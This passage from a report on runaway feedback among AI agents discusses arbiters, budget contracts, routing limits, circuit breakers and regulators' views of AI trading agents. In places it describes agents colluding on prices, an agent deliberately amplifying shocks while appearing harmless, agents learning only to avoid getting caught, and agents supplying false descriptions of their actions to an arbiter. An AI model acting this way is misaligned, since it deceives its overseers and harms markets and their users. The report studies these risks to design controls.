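The arbiter nearly eliminated the swing in the cap, but it is unclear whether a feedback loop had caused that swing. The service agent cannot change the cap, so the cap could not move when that agent ran alone. Natanzi and Tang never ran the efficiency agent alone. It might have moved the cap just as much by itself, because the share of capacity in use rises and falls with traffic.

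The second slice missed its target more often with one agent than with two, so interaction between the agents doesn't explain its problems either. The quotas may not fully explain them. If the slice's own quota stayed at 18 blocks, scaling would have left it at least 12 with only the service agent running. In a separate test, 13 blocks carried 17 megabits per second, twice the target. Natanzi and Tang report that the simulator sometimes starved one of two devices for reasons unrelated to quotas. That could have caused the misses, but low processor use in the main runs is evidence against it.

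Their theory predicts that if the loop gain is above 1, the swings never stop and cover at least 4 blocks. They didn't measure the loop gain. In the second traffic cycle of the five unarbitrated runs, the cap moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks. Only one run reached the predicted minimum of 4 blocks. A movement of 2 is a single step by the efficiency agent.

The proof is only a sketch and seems to have a gap. Its conclusion that the agents must cycle rests on an argument that they can't settle at a particular balance point. But they could also settle elsewhere, with the quota at its upper limit and the cap at its lower limit. That outcome is quite plausible because a larger quota leads to a lower cap, which in turn leads to a larger quota.

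The proof sketch for the claim that arbitration restores convergence has a similar weakness. It assumes that the arbiter rejects any action that harms a more important objective, but the arbiter checks only the quotas and the cap, not the resulting delay or speed.

The waiting time, which is central to that second proof, accounted for only 11 of the arbiter's 548 rejections. The other 537 proposals failed the check that the quotas fit under the cap. None failed the dead-zone check, because the agents always moved by two blocks. The waiting time may have mattered more than these counts suggest, since a proposal that failed two checks might count only under the first. Nobody tested the arbiter without the waiting time.

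The settled values suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the agents were probably deadlocked rather than damped. The quotas began at 22 and 18 blocks under a cap of 48. With the arbiter, the first quota rose to about 26 and the cap fell to about 44, which equals the sum of the two quotas. From then on, the arbiter had to reject any larger quota and any lower cap. It rejected about 110 proposals a run.

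A deadlock can still be a safe outcome. The cap affects delay only when the quotas exceed it, and the arbiter never allows that. The fit check therefore keeps the cap from affecting the first slice's delay, so the gain of that loop is zero however strongly the agents respond. This guarantee is more robust than the one the waiting time provides, but it works by stopping one agent from doing its job.

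The trade-off for this stability was that the protected slice missed its delay target more often with the arbiter than in any other set-up. The simulated radio was noisy, and with only five runs, chance may have contributed to the increase. But when Natanzi and Tang removed the agents and fixed the quotas and cap at the arbitrated values, the slice missed its target 87.0% of the time, so those settings alone account for less than half of the increase. They suggest letting an agent request a larger quota and a higher cap in one proposal, which the current arbiter can't accept.

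Using no agents worked about as well as arbitration, or better, on every measure in the table. The arbitrated agents don't appear to have saved energy either, since the quotas added up to 44 blocks with the arbiter and 40 without agents. The experiment shows that a simple check can stop two agents from fighting over a resource, but not that the arbitrated agents were worth having or that the same checks would work on learning or language-model agents.

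### Budgets and iteration limits

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) begins with an incident from late 2025 in which two of a research system's four agents kept asking each other for clarification for 11 days, at a cost of $47,000. If the spending was steady, a $500 limit would have stopped the agents in under three hours.

One proposal is to give each agent a contract that limits its tokens, model calls, iterations and time before it starts work. An agent that delegates a task has to divide its own budget, so the budgets it hands out can't add up to more than it received. A separate program tracks usage and halts any agent that reaches a limit. It can do this only between calls, because the number of tokens a call used isn't available until the call ends. In one test, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the program stopped it.

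A budget doesn't change the loop gain. If messages double every round, a limit of 1,000 stops them in the tenth round, and a limit of 2,000 allows just one more round. Budgets can also remove damping, because they stop helpful agents as well as harmful ones. If a reviewing agent runs out of tokens before the agents whose errors it corrects, the remaining group may be less stable. The toy market had the same problem when its strong buyer reached a position limit.

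Ye and Tan tested contracts on 70 programming problems, with one language-model agent writing code and another reviewing it. One group had a limit of 50,000 tokens and three iterations. The other had no token limit but could use at most six iterations, so neither group could continue indefinitely.

| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
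| Average iterations | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The difference in problems solved could be due to chance. The 90% saving in tokens is real, but the hard limit of 50,000 tokens probably wasn't the main cause, since average use was far below it. Tokens per call fell by about 80%. The agents with contracts also received regular updates on their remaining budget, which probably made them write less. Such updates can save money, but they don't guarantee stability, because an agent can ignore a prompt.

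In another test, three agents researched 50 topics without allocating more budget than they had. This confirms that the software worked, but the rule it enforced is simple arithmetic. All eight agent frameworks that Ye and Tan compared already let developers limit iterations and running time, so preventing another $47,000 bill mainly requires developers to set those limits.

### Softer routing and fewer links

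An *orchestrator* is a program that decides which agents work on each task. If it sends more work to agents with high scores, and the extra work changes those scores, the routing becomes a feedback loop. In *A General Equilibrium Theory of Orchestrated AI Agent Systems*, Garnier (2026) models this as an economy in which prices respond to demand for each agent's work.

Garnier proves that if every update brings any two possible states of the system closer together by at least a fixed proportion, the system settles at the same outcome wherever it starts. This is an application of a standard result, Banach's fixed-point theorem. Garnier then proposes a more practical condition:

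(1 − ρ) × A × β × P < 1

Here ρ is how quickly the agents' output adjusts, A is the strength of the price response, β is how sharply routing favours high scores, and P is the number of steps in the longest chain of agents. With ρ at 0.5, A at 2 and P at 4, β must be below 0.25. If the condition fails, the orchestrator lowers β, which spreads the work more evenly.

This second condition looks doubtful and is supported only by a sketch. If routing hardly responds to prices, β is close to zero and the condition holds easily, but two different sets of prices might still never converge, because each update starts from the previous prices. Garnier reports no experiment or simulation, and leaves agents that learn or pursue their own goals to later work. It is still reasonable to think that softer routing is safer, and the shopping agents that chased the cheapest provider also settled down when fewer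 of them switched at once.

Restricting which agents can influence which others is a simpler rule and can achieve more. If each of the 11 pricing agents could respond to at most eight of the others, the group's spectral radius would fall from 1.2 to 0.96 or less, and it would not rise above 0.96 however many agents joined.

The shape of the network also affects stability, but which shape is safest depends on how the agents respond to each other. For five agents with a self-correction rate of 0.1, *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* calculates how strong the coupling can be before the group becomes unstable. The limit is 0.40 if every agent influences every other, 0.124 in a ring and 0.10 in a star. These figures come from a linear model in which each agent moves in the opposite direction to the others. If the agents copied each other instead, the same equations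 would give a limit of 0.10 for all three shapes.

The paper also proposes a cryptographic proof that would let a firm show that its influence table meets the condition without revealing the table. The firm would need a new proof only when it changed the configuration. However, the proof covers only the numbers the firm declares, so someone would still have to check that they describe the real agents.

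### When the agents have different owners

A company that owns every agent can impose any of these limits. It can also cap how many other agents each agent starts, and make sure that shutting down an agent also stops the ones it started. This control weakens when agents belong to different organisations, as Reid and colleagues explain in their August 2026 report for the Australian government.

Even if all the organisations follow shared rules, each can normally see only its own agents' records, so none can see a loop that runs through several organisations. Reid and colleagues recommend monitoring the whole group, keeping shared logs, and testing everyone's agents together before deployment. A platform is often best placed to do this. In the booksellers' case, each seller could see the other's price, but Amazon had both price histories and could have checked them automatically.

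The platform can also suspend an agent or refuse to admit it. On the open internet, a company can refuse to deal with particular agents, but nobody can exclude them from the network. According to Reid and colleagues, no single operator can stop a cascade that crosses several platforms, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried.

Limits also need to apply to owners, because one owner can run many agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 each. A limit of one message a minute per agent would allow the average owner 88 messages a minute.

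Reid and colleagues suggest mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting market action, to slow feedback and give others time to respond. But a delay can also destabilise agents that correct errors, as it did with the shared budget, because they may act again before their last action takes effect. Agents subject to a mandatory delay should therefore also have to wait at least as long as that delay before acting again.

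### Why would a firm accept a weaker response?

Some limits protect the firm that adopts them. A spending limit prevents a surprise bill, so most firms have a reason to set one. But damping often benefits everyone else instead. Reid and colleagues warn that an organisation whose agents limit their use of a shared resource soon loses out to organisations whose agents don't.

Suppose 20 agents share a service that handles 100 requests a minute and divides its capacity in proportion to the requests each agent sends. If each sends five a minute, the service handles them all. If one agent raises its rate to 20, it gets about 17 through, and each of the others gets about 4.3. If they all send 20, each gets five through again, but three quarters of the requests fail. Agents that automatically resend failed requests would make the overload worse, much as computers did on the early Internet.

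A voluntary limit won't last long under these conditions. The service could instead give each owner a fixed quota or charge for every request. Reid and colleagues suggest both, among other controls. They also cite research that found communities can sustain shared natural resources with monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that rise with repeated violations. A penalty has to outweigh what the owner gains from the extra requests, and the service has to know who the owner is.

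Some harmful behaviour is profitable for every firm involved. When pricing agents keep prices high together, for example, all the sellers benefit, so none has a reason to report it. Reid and colleagues therefore argue that the shared rules should require firms to monitor their agents for collusion.

### The case for and against a central arbiter

An arbiter's greatest advantage is that it requires no knowledge of how the agents work. It checks each action as it arrives, so an agent's owner can update the model without invalidating a certificate. It also works without the agents' cooperation and can enforce joint limits that no agent could check alone. The checks can take very little computing time. In AURA, this was negligible compared with the quarter of a second the network needed to apply a change.

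But an arbiter can assess only the effects it has information about. AURA accepts each agent's own description of what its action will change. Natanzi and Tang suggest comparing these descriptions with what happens afterwards and isolating agents whose actions don't match. That would catch a false description only after the action had taken effect. The arbiter would also miss any loop that runs outside it, for example through messages the agents send each other directly.

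The arbiter's operator also has to decide whose goals come first. AURA ranked efficiency last, and the efficiency agent's owner might reasonably object. If a marketplace that sells its own products ran the arbiter, it would be setting limits on its competitors' agents. If the arbiter fails, either all the agents stop or they continue without limits, and the operator must choose which.

Central arbitration makes most sense where agents change a few measurable quantities and one operator already controls access, as on an exchange or a mobile network. The operator should favour rules that cut a dangerous link or hold the loop gain below 1, rather than rely on waiting times alone. There is no obvious place to put an arbiter when agents mostly exchange text across many companies. Each owner can limit how much its agents spend, how often they act and whom they deal with. These limits reduce that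 owner's losses but may not stop the other agents from amplifying each other.

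## Do circuit breakers and trading rules prevent runaway amplification?

Circuit breakers and trading rules mostly cap or interrupt runaway amplification after it has started. Some stop trading once prices fall far enough, and others limit how much a single firm can trade. None of the main American or European rules requires the combined response of all firms to stay below the level at which a price fall becomes self-sustaining.

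### How the main rules act on a loop

| Rule | What it does |
|---|---|
| US market-wide circuit breaker, in this form since 2013 | Halts all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20%, trading ends for the day |
| US price bands, since 2013 | Keep trades in most large companies' shares within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price sticks at the edge for 15 seconds, that share pauses for five minutes |
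| SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010 | Makes brokers block orders that would break a preset credit or capital limit, or whose price or size looks like a mistake |
| EU standard RTS 6, in use since 2018 | Makes firms test their trading algorithms, cap their orders and keep a kill switch |

A market-wide halt interrupts the price loop because nobody can sell while the market is closed. The loop gain is zero until trading resumes, when it again depends on the traders' own rules. If nothing about the traders changed during the 15-minute halt, the gain returns to its previous level.

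Price bands limit how fast a share can fall, but they move down with the price. A share that fell steadily, staying just above the lower band without getting stuck at it, could lose roughly 2% a minute and half its value in about 35 minutes.

Rule 15c3-5 leaves an agent's gain unchanged until the agent reaches its limit, like the caps on change that only bounded the swings in the shared budget. The rule works best against faults inside one firm. In August 2012 the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its software should have stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold what a customer wanted. A defect removed this damping by keeping the software from counting completed trades, so it kept sending orders, and other firms' reactions weren't needed to sustain this. The SEC, which regulates US share trading, later found that Knight lacked the controls the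 rule requires.

RTS 6, part of the EU's MiFID II trading law, requires a throttle aimed at this kind of fault. After a strategy has traded a set number of times, the system must switch it off until a staff member turns it back on. The kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders but doesn't reverse trades it has already made. Firms must also stress-test their systems each year at twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. This test shows whether the software can handle a busy day, but not how other firms' algorithms would react to its trading.

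### Limits on each firm and the total response

Suppose 40 firms each sell 300 more shares for every $1 fall in the price, and every 1,000 shares sold lower the price by 10 cents. One firm's selling adds only 3 cents to a $1 fall, too little to concern a supervisor. Together the firms sell 12,000 shares and add $1.20, so the price loop's multiplier m is 1.2 and the fall keeps growing. A limit of 5,000 shares per firm would take effect only after the price had fallen almost $17.

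RTS 6 requires firms to test that an algorithm won't contribute to disorderly trading. This comes closest to a rule against mutual amplification, but it sets no numerical threshold. Each firm also tests only its own algorithm, so all 40 firms in the example could pass and still amplify each other.

Rules that don't govern trading directly, such as capital requirements, can also lower the gain. Jonathan Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system. Hall (2024) said in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech about AI traders, that the committee tries to fight amplification at its source, for example by increasing capital. A firm with more of its own money can absorb a larger loss before it has to sell, so it sells less for each $1 fall in price. But capital requirements don't stop a well-funded agent from selling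 because it predicts that the price will keep falling.

### Selling before the halt

The prospect of a trading halt can also amplify a sell-off. Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it begins, and their selling pushes prices closer to the level that triggers it. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

The best-known example is from China, which introduced a circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. The breaker halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index moved 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. The index fell 5% that day, and reached the 7% limit about seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it hit both limits again, and the session lasted about half an hour, including the halt. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days.

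Those four days don't prove that the breaker caused the falls. China's currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January. Chinese shares also kept falling after the breaker was removed, and lost more than a fifth of their value over the month. The seven minutes between the two limits are harder to explain by bad news alone, but two such days are too few to rule out chance.

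The United States had a similar day under similar limits on 27 October 1997. The Dow Jones index fell 350 points, or about 4.5%, which halted trading for half an hour. When trading resumed, the index took only 24 minutes to reach the next limit, a fall of 550 points or about 7%, and the market closed early. Regulators replaced these limits with much wider ones the following year.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing show how a magnet effect can arise without panic. In their model, investors disagree about what shares are worth, and the more optimistic ones borrow to buy more. These investors couldn't sell during a halt if things got worse, so they have to reduce their borrowing before one begins. The price must then fall far enough for the pessimists to buy their shares. Because investors anticipate this, the breaker lowers prices and increases volatility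 even before it is triggered, and makes a halt more likely. The result is theoretical and concerns rational investors, not AI agents.

A small calculation shows how much the extra selling could matter. Suppose m is normally 0.5, so an outside shock of 3.5% produces a total fall of 7%. Now suppose there is a halt at 7%, and that once the fall passes 5%, traders hurrying to get out raise m to 1.1 for the part beyond 5%. Any shock above 2.5% then pushes the fall to 7% and triggers the halt. A 3% shock would cause a 6% fall without the rule, but with the rule it closes the market.

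AI agents might make this worse if many of them know the limit and start selling at the same distance from it. This is an inference, but an agent given the exchange's rules in its instructions could easily work out that it should sell before the market reaches the limit.

### Halts that bring buyers back

The main argument for halts is that buyers are often slower than sellers. In a 1991 paper, Greenwald and Stein argued that buyers stay away from a crashing market partly because they can't tell what price their orders will get. A pause lets them see how many shares are for sale and decide what the shares are worth. The 2010 flash crash fits this argument, since the price steadied after a five-second pause.

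Halts can then be very effective, but the limits have to be far enough apart. Suppose a 1% shock hits a market in which the sellers alone give an m of 1.2 and respond once a minute. Buyers would bring m down to 0.5, but they need ten minutes to react. Without a halt, the price falls by about 38% before it settles. With a 15-minute halt, the outcome depends on the limits:

| Limits | Fall at first halt | If buyers return during the halt | If they don't |
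|---|---|---|---|
| 7% and 13%, as in the US | 7.4% | Settles at 9.5% | Second halt three minutes after reopening |
| 5% and 7%, as in China | 5.4% | Closes for the day at about 7% | Closes one minute after reopening |

Under the Chinese limits, the market closes even if the halt has worked and the loop is well damped again. The remaining selling shrinks every minute, but it still pushes the market down by more than the 1.6 points left before the closing limit.

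Evidence from March 2020, when fear of Covid-19 set off the American breaker on four days, is more encouraging. The S&P 500 closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2%, and never reached the 13% limit. On the last day it ended above the level at which trading had stopped. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges were judging a system they run, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without halts, but the contrast with China and with 1997 suggests that the wider gap helped.

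Halts in single shares can drive buyers away. On 24 August 2015, price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 US shares and exchange-traded funds, according to the SEC. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares, and traders normally keep its price in line by buying the fund when it is cheaper than the basket. With some of the shares paused, traders couldn't tell what the basket was worth or trade all of it. This removed some of the buying that normally limits a fund's fall, and many funds fell much further than the shares they held.

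In a market full of AI agents, a fifteen-minute halt may not bring buyers back. Programs don't need that long to think, and an agent whose risk limit forbids it to buy will still be unable to buy when trading resumes, unless a person changes the limit or new information arrives.

### How regulators' views of trading agents changed

Hall's 2024 speech was a thought experiment about agents that choose and carry out their own trading strategies. He stressed that he saw no such agents in markets at the time. One of his worries came from image recognition, where changes too small for people to notice can make a neural network label a panda a gibbon. Perhaps a tiny change in prices could likewise switch a trading agent from "buy" to "strong sell". Such an agent has no finite gain at the switching point, so the small-gain theorem couldn't guarantee the stability of any market it joined.

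Hall also worried that an agent might learn that unstable markets are profitable and start to amplify shocks on purpose. It could look harmless on ordinary days and change its behaviour only when a shock arrived. He therefore wanted firms to test agents together in simulated markets, and to use stress tests to find out how strongly each agent reacts to shocks (its gain, in control-theory terms) as well as whether the firm would survive.

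Hall also wanted every trading algorithm to have internal stop limits and a kill switch. Stop limits protect the individual firm, but he noted that firms with similar stop-loss practices can end up selling together. The 50 agents whose loss limits all lay between 2% and 3% sold together in this way. A rule that requires stop limits without setting them at different levels could therefore increase the danger it is meant to reduce.

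In October 2025, Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank currently saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, the journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. If the Bank became concerned, it would normally talk first to the firms involved and then to regulators. The committee later accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank rejected this in April and said it was already running simulations focused on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

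In June 2026 the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, told a European Central Bank forum that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything an agent does. She said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. The question was now not only whether each firm used its models properly, but also whether the system could observe and contain the agents' behaviour.

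Breeden raised two possible remedies for researchers to explore, without committing the Bank to either. The first was a guardrail like a circuit breaker or kill switch that could limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A switch that stopped only AI agents would be risky, because it would stop agents that buy when prices fall as well as those that sell. In the simulations by Ross and colleagues, language-model traders with accurate information kept prices closer to their true value, so stopping all AI agents could remove some of the traders that best steady the market.

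The second remedy was to build public policy aims into the agents' objectives. For instance, an agent's score could include a penalty for selling into a fast fall, which would reduce its gain from selling before any crisis. Few firms would volunteer, because the agent's owner would bear the cost of holding shares while competitors sold. Hall had similarly suggested in 2024 that regulators or exchanges could require firms to train agents on their rule books. He added that someone would need to test whether such an agent valued compliance itself or had only learned to avoid getting caught.

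Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech listed on the Bank of England's *Speeches* page as "Principals and Agents". *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports his warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and leave fewer traders willing to buy and sell. Losing those traders matters most for stability, because they damp price swings.

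Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control "both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics". According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee still considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited, but wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. It also recognised that agents could strain markets even if each one did what its owner intended.

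An October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority supports the view that use is still limited. According to Business Quarter, 80% of firms that completed the full survey used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2% gave agents broad autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Only about 100 firms completed the full survey, and their answers were self-reported. The figures also count firms, not trades, so agents' share of trading could rise quickly if a few large firms adopted them.

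International work has focused on how firms manage AI. On 10 June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the world's largest economies, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI. Business Quarter describes 12 practices, covering areas such as management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. A firm that follows all of them well can still sell at the same time as every other firm.

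### What a rule based on small gain would require

A rule that prevented runaway amplification would have to limit the total response. If firm i sells φᵢ more shares for each further $1 fall, and each share sold lowers the price by λ, supervisors would need to keep

λ × (φ1 + φ2 + … + φn) < 1

with some margin for error. They would also have to decide whether buyers count. A net figure holds only as long as the buyers stay. Counting the sellers alone is stricter and would reject some markets that are stable, but it doesn't depend on traders who are free to leave.

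Stress tests could provide a first estimate. The Bank already runs simulations in several rounds, in which, as Breeden described them, firms respond as they learn what the others have done. To estimate the total response, supervisors could give firms a price fall, add up what they would sell, and work out how much further that selling would push the price. Here are invented results for two scenarios:

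| Fall in the scenario | Further fall caused by firms' selling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 9% | 0.9 |

The market is fragile even though both ratios are below 1, because between the two scenarios each extra point the price falls adds 1.2 points of selling pressure. If selling pressure rises linearly between the tested points, an outside shock of 2% leads to a total fall of 5%, but a shock of 2.1% leads to a fall of more than 10%. Supervisors would therefore have to test falls of many sizes and measure how much selling pressure each extra point adds.

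The harder problem is that firms may not know the answers. A bank can ask its traders what they would do in a crash, though they may answer wrongly. It can run the scenario with an AI agent, but if the agent is opaque, tests give only a lower bound on its gain, and an update may change the result the following week. Suppliers may not help much either. 凤凰网 reports that in the October survey, outside companies provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances.

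Trading records have gaps too. European rules require firms to tag each order with a code identifying the algorithm behind it, but each firm chooses its own codes, and they don't show which AI model the algorithm uses. Supervisors could miss that 30 firms' algorithms depend on the same model. Business Quarter notes that firms themselves will need to establish which system started a transaction, for whom, and with what authority. Even perfect records would show only what agents did in the conditions that occurred, while the rule depends on what they would do in a crash.

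λ also rises when buyers withdraw, so although supervisors can measure it every day, a figure from a calm month would make the loop look safer than it is.

Any limit on the total also has to be translated into a limit for each firm. In the earlier example, 40 firms could each sell up to 250 shares for every $1 fall before m reached 1. If ten more firms joined, each firm's limit would drop to 200, and the existing firms would have to change their agents because of firms they had never dealt with. Supervisors could instead auction the right to sell quickly, or let firms keep strong responses if their selling started at different prices. All of these approaches would restrict how investors can sell their own shares in a falling market, even when they have good reasons to sell, such as a company's bad results.

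Selling can also spread across borders more easily than supervision can. The Bank of England's November report describes hedge funds that borrow heavily to follow similar strategies in several countries' government bonds, and says their selling to reduce debt probably helped raise French borrowing costs. The effect on British bonds was limited this time. But a British supervisor who counted only trades in London could still underestimate the total response, because a fund that loses money on French bonds may have to sell its British ones.
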